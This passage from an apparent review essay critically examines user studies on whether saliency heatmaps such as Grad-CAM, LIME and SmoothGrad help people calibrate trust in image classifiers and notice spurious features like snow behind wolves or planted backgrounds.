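The workers also all compared the same two networks, a problem that more workers wouldn't have solved. If the tidiness of a network's maps had nothing to do with its accuracy, the more accurate of two networks would still have the tidier maps half the time. To show that people can recognize better networks, a study would need many pairs, including some in which the worse network has the tidier maps. Selvaraju and colleagues also report averages without any measure of spread, so we can't tell whether Guided Grad-CAM's extra 0.27 is due to chance.

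The choice between VGG-16 and AlexNet was also too easy to show whether heatmaps help people find dataset bias. Neither network was built to rely on a spurious feature, and accuracy scores were already enough to identify the better one. Auditors need help when those scores are misleading, and in that case workers who preferred tidy maps might well choose a model that relies on a spurious feature.

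### Tidier maps from less accurate networks

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) report a case in which the less accurate networks produced cleaner maps. They trained one version of each network normally, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training plus a step inside the network that blurs its feature maps. Adversarial training uses images altered to cause mistakes, so that the network learns to resist them. Plain gradient maps (not Grad-CAM) looked noisy for the normally trained version and cleaner for the other two.

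The raters were 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. They saw the maps in random order without knowing which version each came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification based on it. The images came from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

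| Training | Enough information | Trust | Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, tampered CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% | 54.3% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% | 53.9% |

Trust rose by more than a point between the first row and the last, while the error rate on ordinary images roughly doubled. Someone worried about tampering would have good reason to prefer the adversarially trained networks, but the students knew nothing about how the networks handled tampering. They commented on how the maps looked, calling the ordinary ones "too noisy" and praising the smoothed ones for matching the object.

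The maps' faithfulness doesn't explain much of the rise either. Bhusal and colleagues measured it by removing the highest-ranked pixels and recording how far accuracy fell, and on CIFAR-10 the three versions scored 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24. (Even the highest trust rating, 3.14, is close to the neutral midpoint, so the cleaner maps mostly replaced distrust with indifference.)

### Preferring a map and trusting a model

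Some studies measure trust by asking which of two heatmaps people prefer. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2018) did this for a method that changes how Grad-CAM weights the feature maps. In the paper's example, three feature maps of 80 cells each detect patterns covering 15, 4 and 2 cells. The gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM's averaging gives the feature maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest pattern almost disappears from the heatmap. If the patterns came from three dogs at different distances, the furthest dog would look unimportant.

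Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \beta^{c,k}_{ij} \, \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right)$$

In the example, $\beta$ is 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 in the cells where the three patterns appear, so every feature map gets a weight of 1 and the heatmap highlights all three dogs equally. In general, the method calculates $\beta$ from higher-order derivatives of the score. The resulting heatmaps tend to cover more of each object.

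To test trust, Chattopadhyay and colleagues recruited 13 people who knew nothing about deep learning. They showed them 250 photographs from five ImageNet classes on which VGG-16 did especially well, each with a Grad-CAM map and a Grad-CAM++ map. The participants knew the class and chose the map that best described the object, or "same" if they saw no difference. The votes on each photograph added up to one point. Grad-CAM++ got 109.69 points (about 44%), Grad-CAM 56.08 (22%) and "same" 84.23 (34%).

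Chattopadhyay and colleagues interpret this as evidence that Grad-CAM++ makes people trust the model more. But participants judged how well a map described an object, so a faithful map of a network that relies on the background would be rated worse.

Both maps also explained the same predictions by the same network, VGG-16. The network was equally reliable with either map, so there was no right answer. If Grad-CAM++ did make people trust it more, that would be an improvement only if they had trusted it too little before, which the study didn't measure.

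The paper also tests faithfulness without human judgement, by dimming each photograph where the heatmap is cold and classifying it again. VGG-16's confidence fell by an average of 36.84% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% with Grad-CAM. A map that was hot everywhere would leave the photograph unchanged and cause no fall, so part of Grad-CAM++'s advantage may come from larger hot regions.

### How to measure calibration

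Measuring calibrated trust requires cases in which the researchers know whether the classifier was right. Write $a$ for the share of correct predictions that people accept and $b$ for the share of wrong predictions that they accept. The gap $a - b$ is zero if people accept right and wrong predictions equally often, and 1 if they accept every right prediction and reject every wrong one. If the classifier is right with probability $p$, the share of predictions that people judge correctly is

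$$J = p\,a + (1 - p)(1 - b)$$

Suppose that tidier maps make people accept 10 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong predictions. Trust rises and the gap $a - b$ stays the same, but the share of correct judgements changes by $0.1 \times (2p - 1)$. That is a rise of 6 points for a classifier that is right 80% of the time ($p = 0.8$) and a fall of 2 points for one that is right 40% of the time ($p = 0.4$). If most predictions in an experiment are correct, heatmaps can therefore seem to help people make better decisions when they only make people accept more predictions.

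### Judging predictions with the labels hidden

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured both $a$ and $b$. They ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, 950 people in total, and tested Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image, so its heatmap is part of its calculation. ProtoPNet compares regions of the image with typical patches from the training images, and ProtoTree does the same in a decision tree.

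The images came from ImageNet and CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants would have to use the explanations rather than their own knowledge of birds or household objects. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct.

| Images and method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Gap |
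|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 points |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 points |

Participants shown Grad-CAM maps of birds accepted about two-thirds of the wrong predictions, and their acceptance rate for correct ones was only 5.2 percentage points higher. That gap could easily be due to chance, since there were only 50 participants and their scores varied widely. On ImageNet the gap was larger, but participants still accepted more than half of the wrong predictions.

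Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in that people tend to believe a prediction when they see an explanation for it. That may be right, but people might also accept most of a computer's predictions with or without an explanation. The studies had no condition without explanations, because participants would then have had nothing to judge from. The table is therefore good evidence about calibration but can't show how much the maps raised trust.

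The results for BagNet show that people can struggle to identify a classifier's prediction even when the heatmaps faithfully reflect how it was made. BagNet predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so a person could in principle find its answer by looking for the reddest map. But when participants chose among four BagNet heatmaps of a bird, they identified the predicted class only 50.4% of the time when the prediction was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. The maps for closely competing classes probably looked too similar for people to compare their totals by eye.

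Kim and colleagues' main test, the distinction task, also used four maps. Participants saw explanations for four possible classes of the same photograph, without names, and chose the class they thought was correct. They also chose the class they thought the classifier had predicted. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

| Participants tried to choose | Birds, classifier right | Birds, classifier wrong | ImageNet, classifier right | ImageNet, classifier wrong |
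|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| The class the classifier predicted | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

The 71.2% may only show that participants could recognize which class the classifier favoured, because that class is also the correct one whenever the classifier is right. For photographs of birds that the classifier got wrong, participants identified its choice 53.6% of the time but the correct class only 26.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. The Grad-CAM map for the chosen class apparently tends to look convincing whether or not that class is correct. Recognizing the classifier's choice from the maps adds little in ordinary use, because the classifier already tells people which class it chose.

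The participants still valued the explanations, even though these had helped them little in the tasks they had just done. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over the one with explanations. Averaged over all the studies, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk tasks, such as naming birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk tasks, such as driving.

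### Heatmaps against similar photographs

HIVE hides the labels, which makes its test strict but artificial, because people who use a classifier normally see its answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed participants a photograph with a ResNet-34's predicted label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. The photographs came from ImageNet and Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds that most people can't tell apart.

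They divided 320 people without special expertise into groups that saw different explanations. One group saw only the confidence score, and the others also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that gives the predicted class the highest score
- a map from a separate network that highlights the most prominent object and takes no account of the classifier
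- the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class.

The map of the most prominent object is a control that the comparison of VGG-16 with AlexNet lacked. It looks like a heatmap but contains no information about the classifier, so a real explanation should help people more than this map does.

| Shown with the confidence score | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, Stanford Dogs |
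|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Most prominent object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Similar photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people scored 0.14 points higher with Grad-CAM than with the confidence score alone, and about half a point higher than with the control map. With roughly 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a true effect of a few points in either direction, but there is no sign of a large one. People did significantly better with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM. On dogs, people did significantly worse with either similar photographs or extremal perturbation than with the confidence score alone.

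These numbers depend on the mix of images. A third were photographs that the classifier labeled correctly, a third were ordinary photographs that it mislabeled, and a third were adversarial images, altered too slightly for most people to notice but enough to make the classifier mislabel them. A participant who rejected every label would have been correct about 67% of the time, more often than any group was on dogs.

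Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated how accurate people would be on natural photographs in their usual proportions. For comparison, they used a rule that accepts a label whenever the classifier's confidence passes a threshold. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.79% of the time, people with only the confidence score were right 84.79% of the time, and people with heatmaps were right up to 88.77% of the time.

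This is the study's most favourable result for heatmaps, but the group shown the control map was among those that beat the rule by roughly 6 to 8 points. The control map contains no information about the classifier, so the benefit can't have come from such information. Perhaps any map helps by drawing attention to the object in a cluttered picture. On natural photographs of dogs, the rule was right 81.14% of the time. Only people shown similar photographs did better, at 82.88%, while those shown confidence scores or heatmaps did worse.

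In one example, the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The heatmap highlighted the bird, as it would have if the label had been right. The three training photographs showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so a person could see the mistake without knowing either species. Similar photographs can mislead people about dogs, because when the classifier confuses two nearly identical breeds, photographs of the wrong breed seem to confirm the label. On adversarial photographs of dogs, any explanation tended to make people agree with the wrong label, and the confidence score on its own worked best.

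Heatmaps that locate the object more accurately may not solve this, because even a perfect outline of a dog doesn't help someone decide whether it is a Gordon setter. Nguyen and colleagues measured the correlation between how well each map located the object and how often people judged the prediction correctly. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and the correlations for dogs and for extremal perturbation were close to zero. Kim and colleagues also found almost no relation between localization and people's confidence in a prediction.

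Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.00% of the time, compared with 76.67% for the six who used similar photographs. With groups this small, the difference could be chance. No expert group worked without explanations, so the test can't show whether Grad-CAM helped or hurt. The Grad-CAM users knew how the method works, but their judgements were still far from reliable, since they would have scored about the same by rejecting every label.

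### Picking mushrooms

Accepting a wrong label had no bad consequences for participants in these experiments. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024) reports an experiment with higher, though imagined, stakes. Its 501 participants pictured themselves collecting mushrooms for a stew with the help of an app that identified species from photographs. Some edible species look very much like poisonous ones. The parasol mushroom, for example, resembles the death cap, and about 30 grams of death cap can kill a person.

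All participants saw the predicted species, their probabilities and whether they were edible. One group saw only this information. A second group also saw Grad-CAM maps, a third saw similar photographs, and a fourth saw maps linked to concepts such as parts of a mushroom. Similar photographs improved decisions the most, and the paper concludes that Grad-CAM may be less useful to ordinary users than expected.

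The effects also varied by mushroom. According to *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the researchers' own account of the project, they had sorted the explanations into reassuring and concerning ones. A Grad-CAM map that highlighted only odd parts of the background would count as concerning. Explanations seemed to work best when a reassuring one came with a correct prediction or a concerning one with a wrong one.

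A reassuring map makes people more likely to accept a prediction, and a concerning one makes them less likely to. Calibration therefore requires concerning maps to accompany wrong predictions more often than correct ones; otherwise the gap $a - b$ doesn't grow. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the heatmaps mostly highlighted the main object whether the prediction was right or wrong, so they gave people little reason to treat the two differently. We can't infer from the mushroom experiment how often a classifier's mistakes come with concerning maps in practice, because the researchers hand-picked the photographs from hundreds of candidates and made sure to include both kinds.

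Two earlier experiments in the same project gave more encouraging results for explanations that combined Grad-CAM with similar photographs. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues tested 410 people and found that those who saw this combination made better decisions and trusted the AI more appropriately than those who saw no explanation. A short lesson on how the AI worked had no effect. The researchers then repeated the experiment at an arts festival in Linz, where 328 visitors searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms.

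The festival visitors also made better decisions with the explanations, but some of the earlier results on self-reported trust didn't replicate. Trust ratings may therefore be a less stable measure than people's decisions. Many visitors said they had trouble with Grad-CAM and had looked mainly at the similar photographs. This and the later experiment suggest that most of the benefit of combining the two came from the photographs.

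### Heatmaps as a check on written explanations

Heatmaps may be more useful alongside written explanations, which can make people trust an AI system too much. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports a study in which 85 healthcare practitioners examined chest X-rays with advice from an AI system. They received written explanations, heatmaps or both, and the researchers varied whether the advice and the explanations were factually correct. Written explanations made the practitioners rely too much on the system, and adding heatmaps reduced this overreliance.

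One plausible reason for the result is that heatmaps are easier to check than written explanations. A fluent sentence about a shadow on the left lung can sound right even when it's wrong, but a reader can see whether a heatmap highlights the wrong side of the chest. The improvement is relative to written explanations alone, so it doesn't imply that practitioners judge better with a heatmap than with no explanation.

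### Right answers for the wrong reason

When a classifier relies on a spurious feature, it can be right to accept one of its predictions but wrong to trust the classifier itself. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a wolf in snow, and the heatmap highlights only the snow. Someone deciding whether to accept the label should probably accept it, because it is correct, but someone deciding whether to deploy the classifier should be worried. In the studies by Kim, Nguyen and their colleagues, a participant who rejected this prediction because of the snow would have made an error, despite noticing the flaw an auditor needs to know about.

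Conversely, a classifier that relies on an animal's shape may still mistake a husky for a wolf, with a heatmap that neatly outlines the animal. People who used heatmaps to judge single predictions would then distrust the correct prediction and trust the wrong one, doing worse than people without heatmaps. Poor results on single predictions therefore don't rule out that heatmaps help people recognize a model that relies on spurious cues. Only experiments with a planted bias can test that directly.

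## Do heatmaps help people notice a spurious feature?

In four experiments, researchers deliberately trained classifiers on biased data and showed people heatmaps from them. In the first two, people who saw the maps became better at working out what the classifier relied on. In the third, many noticed that the maps looked wrong but did not firmly reject the classifier. In the fourth, people did no better than chance with one biased model and slightly worse than chance with another. Of the four, only *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM.

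### Snow behind the wolf

The wolf and husky example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME. The researchers hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a linear classifier on the output of an early layer of Inception, so it was unlikely to learn features such as muzzle shape. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

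The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were right. The classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers independently and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

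| | Before seeing maps | After seeing maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The number of students who did not mention the snow fell from 15 at first to two at the end. So at least 13 of the 15 changed their answer, which is far too many to attribute to chance. At least seven of the ten who had trusted the classifier stopped trusting it.

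The study had no control group, so it is harder to say how much of this the maps caused. The same students answered twice, and being asked again is itself a hint that the first answer missed something. Some might have spotted the snow on a second look without any map, and a group that saw the plain photographs twice would have shown how many.

The ten photographs also made the snow easier to notice. They included a misclassified husky in snow and a misclassified wolf without snow, which helped separate the effect of the snow from that of the animal, and 12 students had named the snow before they saw any maps. An engineer whose test images come from the same biased collection would see few such mistakes, or none. Maps might then help more, because there is less other evidence, or help less, because nothing else looks suspicious.

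Someone also has to choose which maps to show. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that individual maps can look valid even when the model relies on a spurious feature, because not every image contains the feature. The LIME paper describes a procedure for picking a varied set of examples, which helped people choose the better of two text classifiers in a test. The paper leaves the version for images to future work.

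*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) criticizes the study for using a very simple scenario, with two classes and an obvious bias. (It also describes all ten predictions as incorrect, although only two were.) The students also never judged a normal classifier. Distrust was the right answer, so maps that made people suspicious of every classifier would have produced the same fall in trust, from ten students to three. The rise in the number who mentioned snow is better evidence, since general suspicion wouldn't lead people to name the right feature.

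### Predicting the classifier's answers

Colin and colleagues repeated the wolf and husky test with the comparison groups that the first study lacked. They measured simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the classifier's output on new images, instead of asking about trust. Someone who has worked out that the classifier uses snow will predict "wolf" for a husky in a snowfield, while someone who only finds the maps convincing may not.

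Each participant studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. They did this three times. One group saw no heatmaps, and six groups each saw heatmaps from a different method. A control group saw maps that highlight whatever is visually conspicuous, regardless of the classifier. Each group had about 30 people, and everyone took part in only one group.

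The researchers removed the maps during the tests because a map can reveal the answer it was made to explain. Participants could still look back at the last five examples, so the tests depended less on memory. The classifier misclassified half the animals shown, so a person who simply named the animal would score 50%.

The study's main measure is the Utility score. Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's answer to a new photograph $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ for the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ examples with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ for the prediction of a person who has studied the same examples without maps. Then

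$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\left(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\right)}{P\left(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\right)}$$

A value of 1 means the maps made no difference. The overall Utility score combines the ratios for 5, 10 and 15 examples. Colin and colleagues define it as the area under a curve, but the published scores match a plain average of the three ratios. For Grad-CAM, the ratios are 77.6/55.7 = 1.39, 85.7/66.2 = 1.29 and 84.1/62.9 = 1.34, which average 1.34.

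The results for huskies and wolves come from 242 participants:

| Maps shown with the examples | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 1 |
| Control | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 0.95 |
| Plain gradient | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 1.06 |
| Gradient times input | 65.8% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 1.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% | 1.15 |
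| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% | 1.20 |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% | 1.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 1.34 |

In the second session, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted about six of the seven answers correctly, compared with 4.6 for people who had seen no maps. Of the six methods, only Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no maps.

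The control group's results make it unlikely that Grad-CAM helped only by making people look harder at the photographs. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for that is weak because the control maps scored 1.02 in their second task.

This is good evidence that Grad-CAM can help people work out that a classifier relies on the background. But the participants had an easier job than an auditor. They knew they had to find the classifier's rule, and a practice round had taught them how to use maps to find it. The classifier was also wrong so often that they saw many mistakes that gave clues to its rule. The group without maps saw the same mistakes, so the mistakes can't explain Grad-CAM's advantage, but nobody tested whether Grad-CAM would still have an advantage without those mistakes.

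### Why snow suits a coarse map

The second task used a classifier for leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape. The 240 participants had to discover that the classifier used fine details, apparently the leaf's veins or edge. The plain gradient, which had been nearly useless for snow, tied with SmoothGrad for the best score at 1.13. Both were significantly better than no maps, as were integrated gradients at 1.11. Grad-CAM scored 1.10, not significantly better than no maps.

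Utility scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable, because the maximum score depends on how often people are right without maps. If that share is $b$, the score can't exceed $1/b$. People were right about 75% of the time on the leaves without maps, so the highest possible score there was about 1.33, compared with 1.63 for huskies and wolves. Grad-CAM still did less well on the leaves after allowing for this, achieving about 30% of the possible improvement there and over half on the huskies and wolves.

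Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the feature explains the change. The gradient can jump sharply from one pixel to the next, so a plain gradient map breaks a large snowfield into scattered specks. A viewer can't tell whether the specks mark one large region or many small details. Grad-CAM shows the snowfield as a single blob. But a leaf vein may be thinner than one cell of the feature map, so Grad-CAM is too coarse to show it clearly. Occlusion has the same problem because it covers squares a tenth of the image wide. The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results, but it fits how the methods work, and Schneider also found that Grad-CAM did badly on small objects.

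The wolf and husky task was therefore nearly ideal for Grad-CAM. The snow fills much of the photograph, is separate from the animal and looks nothing like grass. The source tag in the horse photographs or the metal token in the chest X-rays would have been a harder test, but none of these four experiments used a feature that small.

Grad-CAM would not have scored best on the usual test of faithfulness, which removes the highest-ranked pixels. Colin and colleagues found that methods that did well on this test were, if anything, less useful to people. On huskies and wolves, the simplest maps, meaning those that compressed to the smallest files, helped most. Both patterns rest on only six methods, and the faithfulness test is imperfect. Even so, an engineer who chose a method by its faithfulness score alone might well pick one that people can't use.

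### Two kinds of fox

In the third task, 241 people tried to predict how a ResNet-50 would classify photographs of red foxes and kit foxes, two ImageNet classes that the network often confuses. Again, half the network's answers they saw were wrong. The overall test found no significant difference between the groups, including the one without maps. Grad-CAM had the lowest Utility score, 0.90. People who saw its maps were correct 54.4%, 52.5% and 54.1% of the time in the three sessions, compared with 58.8%, 62.2% and 58.8% for people without maps, but because the overall test wasn't significant, this isn't evidence that Grad-CAM made predictions worse.

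Colin and colleagues think the maps failed because they show which part of the image the network used but not what it detected there. If the maps for both foxes highlight the ears, a viewer learns that the ears matter but not whether the network associates each fox with pointed or rounded ears. With wolves and huskies, the location is nearly enough, because viewers can see that one highlighted region is snow and the other is grass.

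To test this idea, they compared the patches that each method highlighted for the two classes, using a measure that approximates how similar two pictures look to people. For Grad-CAM, the similarity was 0.24 for huskies and wolves, 0.31 for the leaves and 0.38 for the foxes. Across all the methods and tasks, maps were less useful when the highlighted patches looked more alike.

There were only three tasks, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. The researchers had planted a simple rule in the wolf and husky classifier, but nobody knows whether the fox network's mistakes follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 examples. If they don't, no explanation could have helped. Still, if the idea is right, people would have the same trouble with a classifier that relied on an animal's colour instead of its shape.

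### Is this model ready to sell?

Working out what a classifier relies on is only useful if people then act on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, studied the maps and people's decisions separately. (Julius Adebayo also led the earlier work on heatmaps of scrambled networks.)

They first checked whether heatmaps mark a planted background. They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When they gave it the backgrounds with no animals, it still predicted the matching class 97% of the time, so it was relying on the background.

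They then compared maps from 15 methods, not including Grad-CAM, with an ideal map in which all the heat lies on the background. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on SSIM, the measure of visual similarity also used in the scrambling tests, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. They also made a looser comparison, weighting the ideal map by the heat that the same method gave to the background on its own. Every method scored at least 0.78 on this comparison, while a random map scored almost zero. Adebayo and colleagues reasonably conclude that the maps revealed the planted background.

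The study of people's decisions used a different network, a ResNet-50 that classified ten breeds of dog. The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% said they had experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four breeds at a time, each with the predicted breed and a map, and rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also gave a reason, either from a list or in their own words.

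The spurious model was trained on images in which each breed had its own background, with beagles in a canyon, Saint Bernards by a waterfall and Great Pyrenees in snow. Participants also rated a normal model and three other faulty cases: a model with a randomized final layer, a model trained on random labels, and a normal model applied to breeds it had never seen.

| Map | Normal model, median | Spurious model, median | Normal model, mean | Spurious model, mean |
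|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people were unsure about the spurious model and rejected it less convincingly than the other faulty models. The model trained on random labels, for example, got an average of 1.31 with SmoothGrad. But people rejected the other faulty models mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The researchers had chosen breeds they knew well, and they note that people might rely less on the labels in a task where they have no prior knowledge.

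Participants saw the spurious model's answers for dogs on the backgrounds it had learned, where its labels were presumably mostly right, so the main clue to the fault was the heatmap. A wrong label is a much clearer sign of a fault than an odd heatmap, which probably explains why participants were surer about the other models. For every heatmap method, most participants said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the model. A tester can notice that the map highlights the canyon and still think the classifier is fit to sell because it labels beagles correctly.

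According to the abstract, participants "fail to identify defective models using attributions", which seems too harsh for two of the three methods. With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, participants rated the spurious model an average of 1.5 and 1.8 points lower than the normal one, a large difference on a five-point scale. No group rated the models without maps, so part of the difference could come from the photographs, since dogs on substituted backgrounds may look strange. But the photographs are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because with integrated gradients, participants didn't rate the same spurious model lower than the normal one.

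The most troubling result in the study was for integrated gradients, where people rated the spurious model 0.24 points higher than the normal one. This small gap might be chance, but even equal ratings would mean that the maps had failed to help people tell the two models apart.

### Faces seen only from the front

Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, tested a subtler bias. They trained three convolutional networks to recognize synthetic faces. They trained the fair model on a balanced collection, one biased model on data in which dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front, and the other on data in which light-skinned faces appeared only from the front. The 40 participants each made 32 comparisons between models, using maps from layer-wise relevance propagation.

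When the fair model was paired with the one whose training images showed dark-skinned faces only from the front, people chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, which is consistent with guessing (p = .36). In the other pairing, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time (p = .005). Their confidence was also not reliably related to which model was fair, so it would not have identified the good judgements.

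Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that maps alone don't reliably expose bias and can mislead non-experts. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because the binomial test treats every choice as independent, and each person made many choices. If a few participants strongly preferred one model's maps, the p-value would understate the uncertainty.

This bias comes from a lack of training photographs that show faces of some skin tones from the side, so unlike reliance on snow, it doesn't correspond to anything visible in a single photograph. A fair model and a biased one might both rely on the eyes and nose, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight those features for both. Viewers would have to infer from small differences between the heatmaps which model had seen more varied poses. A direct test would measure how often each model fails on turned faces of each skin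 tone.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Planted bias | Maps | What people had to do | Normal or fair model included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Should I Trust You?* | Snow behind wolves | LIME | Say whether they trusted the classifier and how it worked | No |
| Colin and colleagues, first task | Snow and grass | Grad-CAM and five others | Predict its answers | No |
| Adebayo and colleagues | A background for each breed | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Decide whether it was ready to sell | Yes |
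| Rodrigues and colleagues | One skin tone seen only from the front | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Choose between two models | Yes |

The type of bias probably explains the largest part of the disagreement. In each of the three experiments with a planted background, at least one kind of map seemed to help, while none did in the experiment with a bias in pose. Colin and colleagues' results also support this, since Grad-CAM had the best score on the snow task and the worst on the fox task. But maps don't always help, even when the feature has a clear location. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, cites an earlier experiment in which people couldn't always tell from the maps whether a classifier had relied on the intended features of an image or on a caption.

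The experiments also gave people different tasks. Some required people to predict a classifier's answers, so they had to find its rule, and being generally suspicious or generally impressed didn't help. Others required a verdict, which people could give by checking whether the map looked right. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study of maps for text, calls this habit explanation confirmation bias. The researchers admit that, before the study began, they too thought well of a map when it marked the words they would have marked.

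That habit happens to lead viewers to the right answer when the planted feature is a background, because they expect heat on the dog and see it on the canyon. It doesn't help with the faces, because viewers expect heat on the face whether the model is fair or biased. The habit would also lead people to reject a normal model whose maps look untidy, which may be why the normal dog classifier scored only 2.81 with integrated gradients.

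In the experiments that compared several heatmaps, the choice of map mattered. On the wolves and huskies, Grad-CAM's Utility was 1.34 and the plain gradient's was 1.06. SmoothGrad helped people in that experiment and the one with dog breeds, while integrated gradients did not significantly help in the first and failed in the second. The plain gradient was less consistent. It did little for people predicting answers about wolves but seemed to help the quality testers.

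Across the wider literature, the type of map seems to matter less. The later version of the review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), concludes that factors related to the explanation had surprisingly little effect on how well people did, while the AI's accuracy had a strong effect. Grad-CAM therefore might not have helped the participants who judged the faces. That experiment differed from the one with wolves in its bias, its question and its maps, so isolating the effect of the maps would require showing people Grad-CAM maps for the same face models.

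## Can heatmaps reveal a spurious feature that nobody suspected?

At least once, a heatmap has revealed a spurious feature that nobody had suspected, by highlighting a source tag on one of the horse photographs. But the tag was in that photograph, and a line of text obviously isn't part of a horse. A map can't highlight a feature that is absent from every image the auditor inspects, and when a map highlights a spurious feature, the auditor still has to recognize that it shouldn't matter.

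Rare features are easy to miss. If a feature appears in 1% of images, an auditor who inspects 50 maps at random has about a 60% chance of never seeing it. The auditor would need to inspect about 300 maps for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give an example of a heatmap that couldn't show the cause of an error because the cause was a missing feature. They added a red square to the training photographs of sheep but not to those of cows, and the network learned to use the square to identify sheep. It then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, the Grad-CAM map mostly highlighted the sheep, although the missing square had caused the error.

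A map sometimes highlights the place where a feature would be, even when the feature is absent. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that learned to associate a white square in the corner with the class "automobile". The hottest point of its Grad-CAM maps fell on that corner in 100% of the images with the square and 92% of the images without it. For plain saliency maps, the figures were 96% and 56%. A gradient measures how the score would change if the pixels changed, so an empty corner can be highlighted if white pixels there would raise the score.

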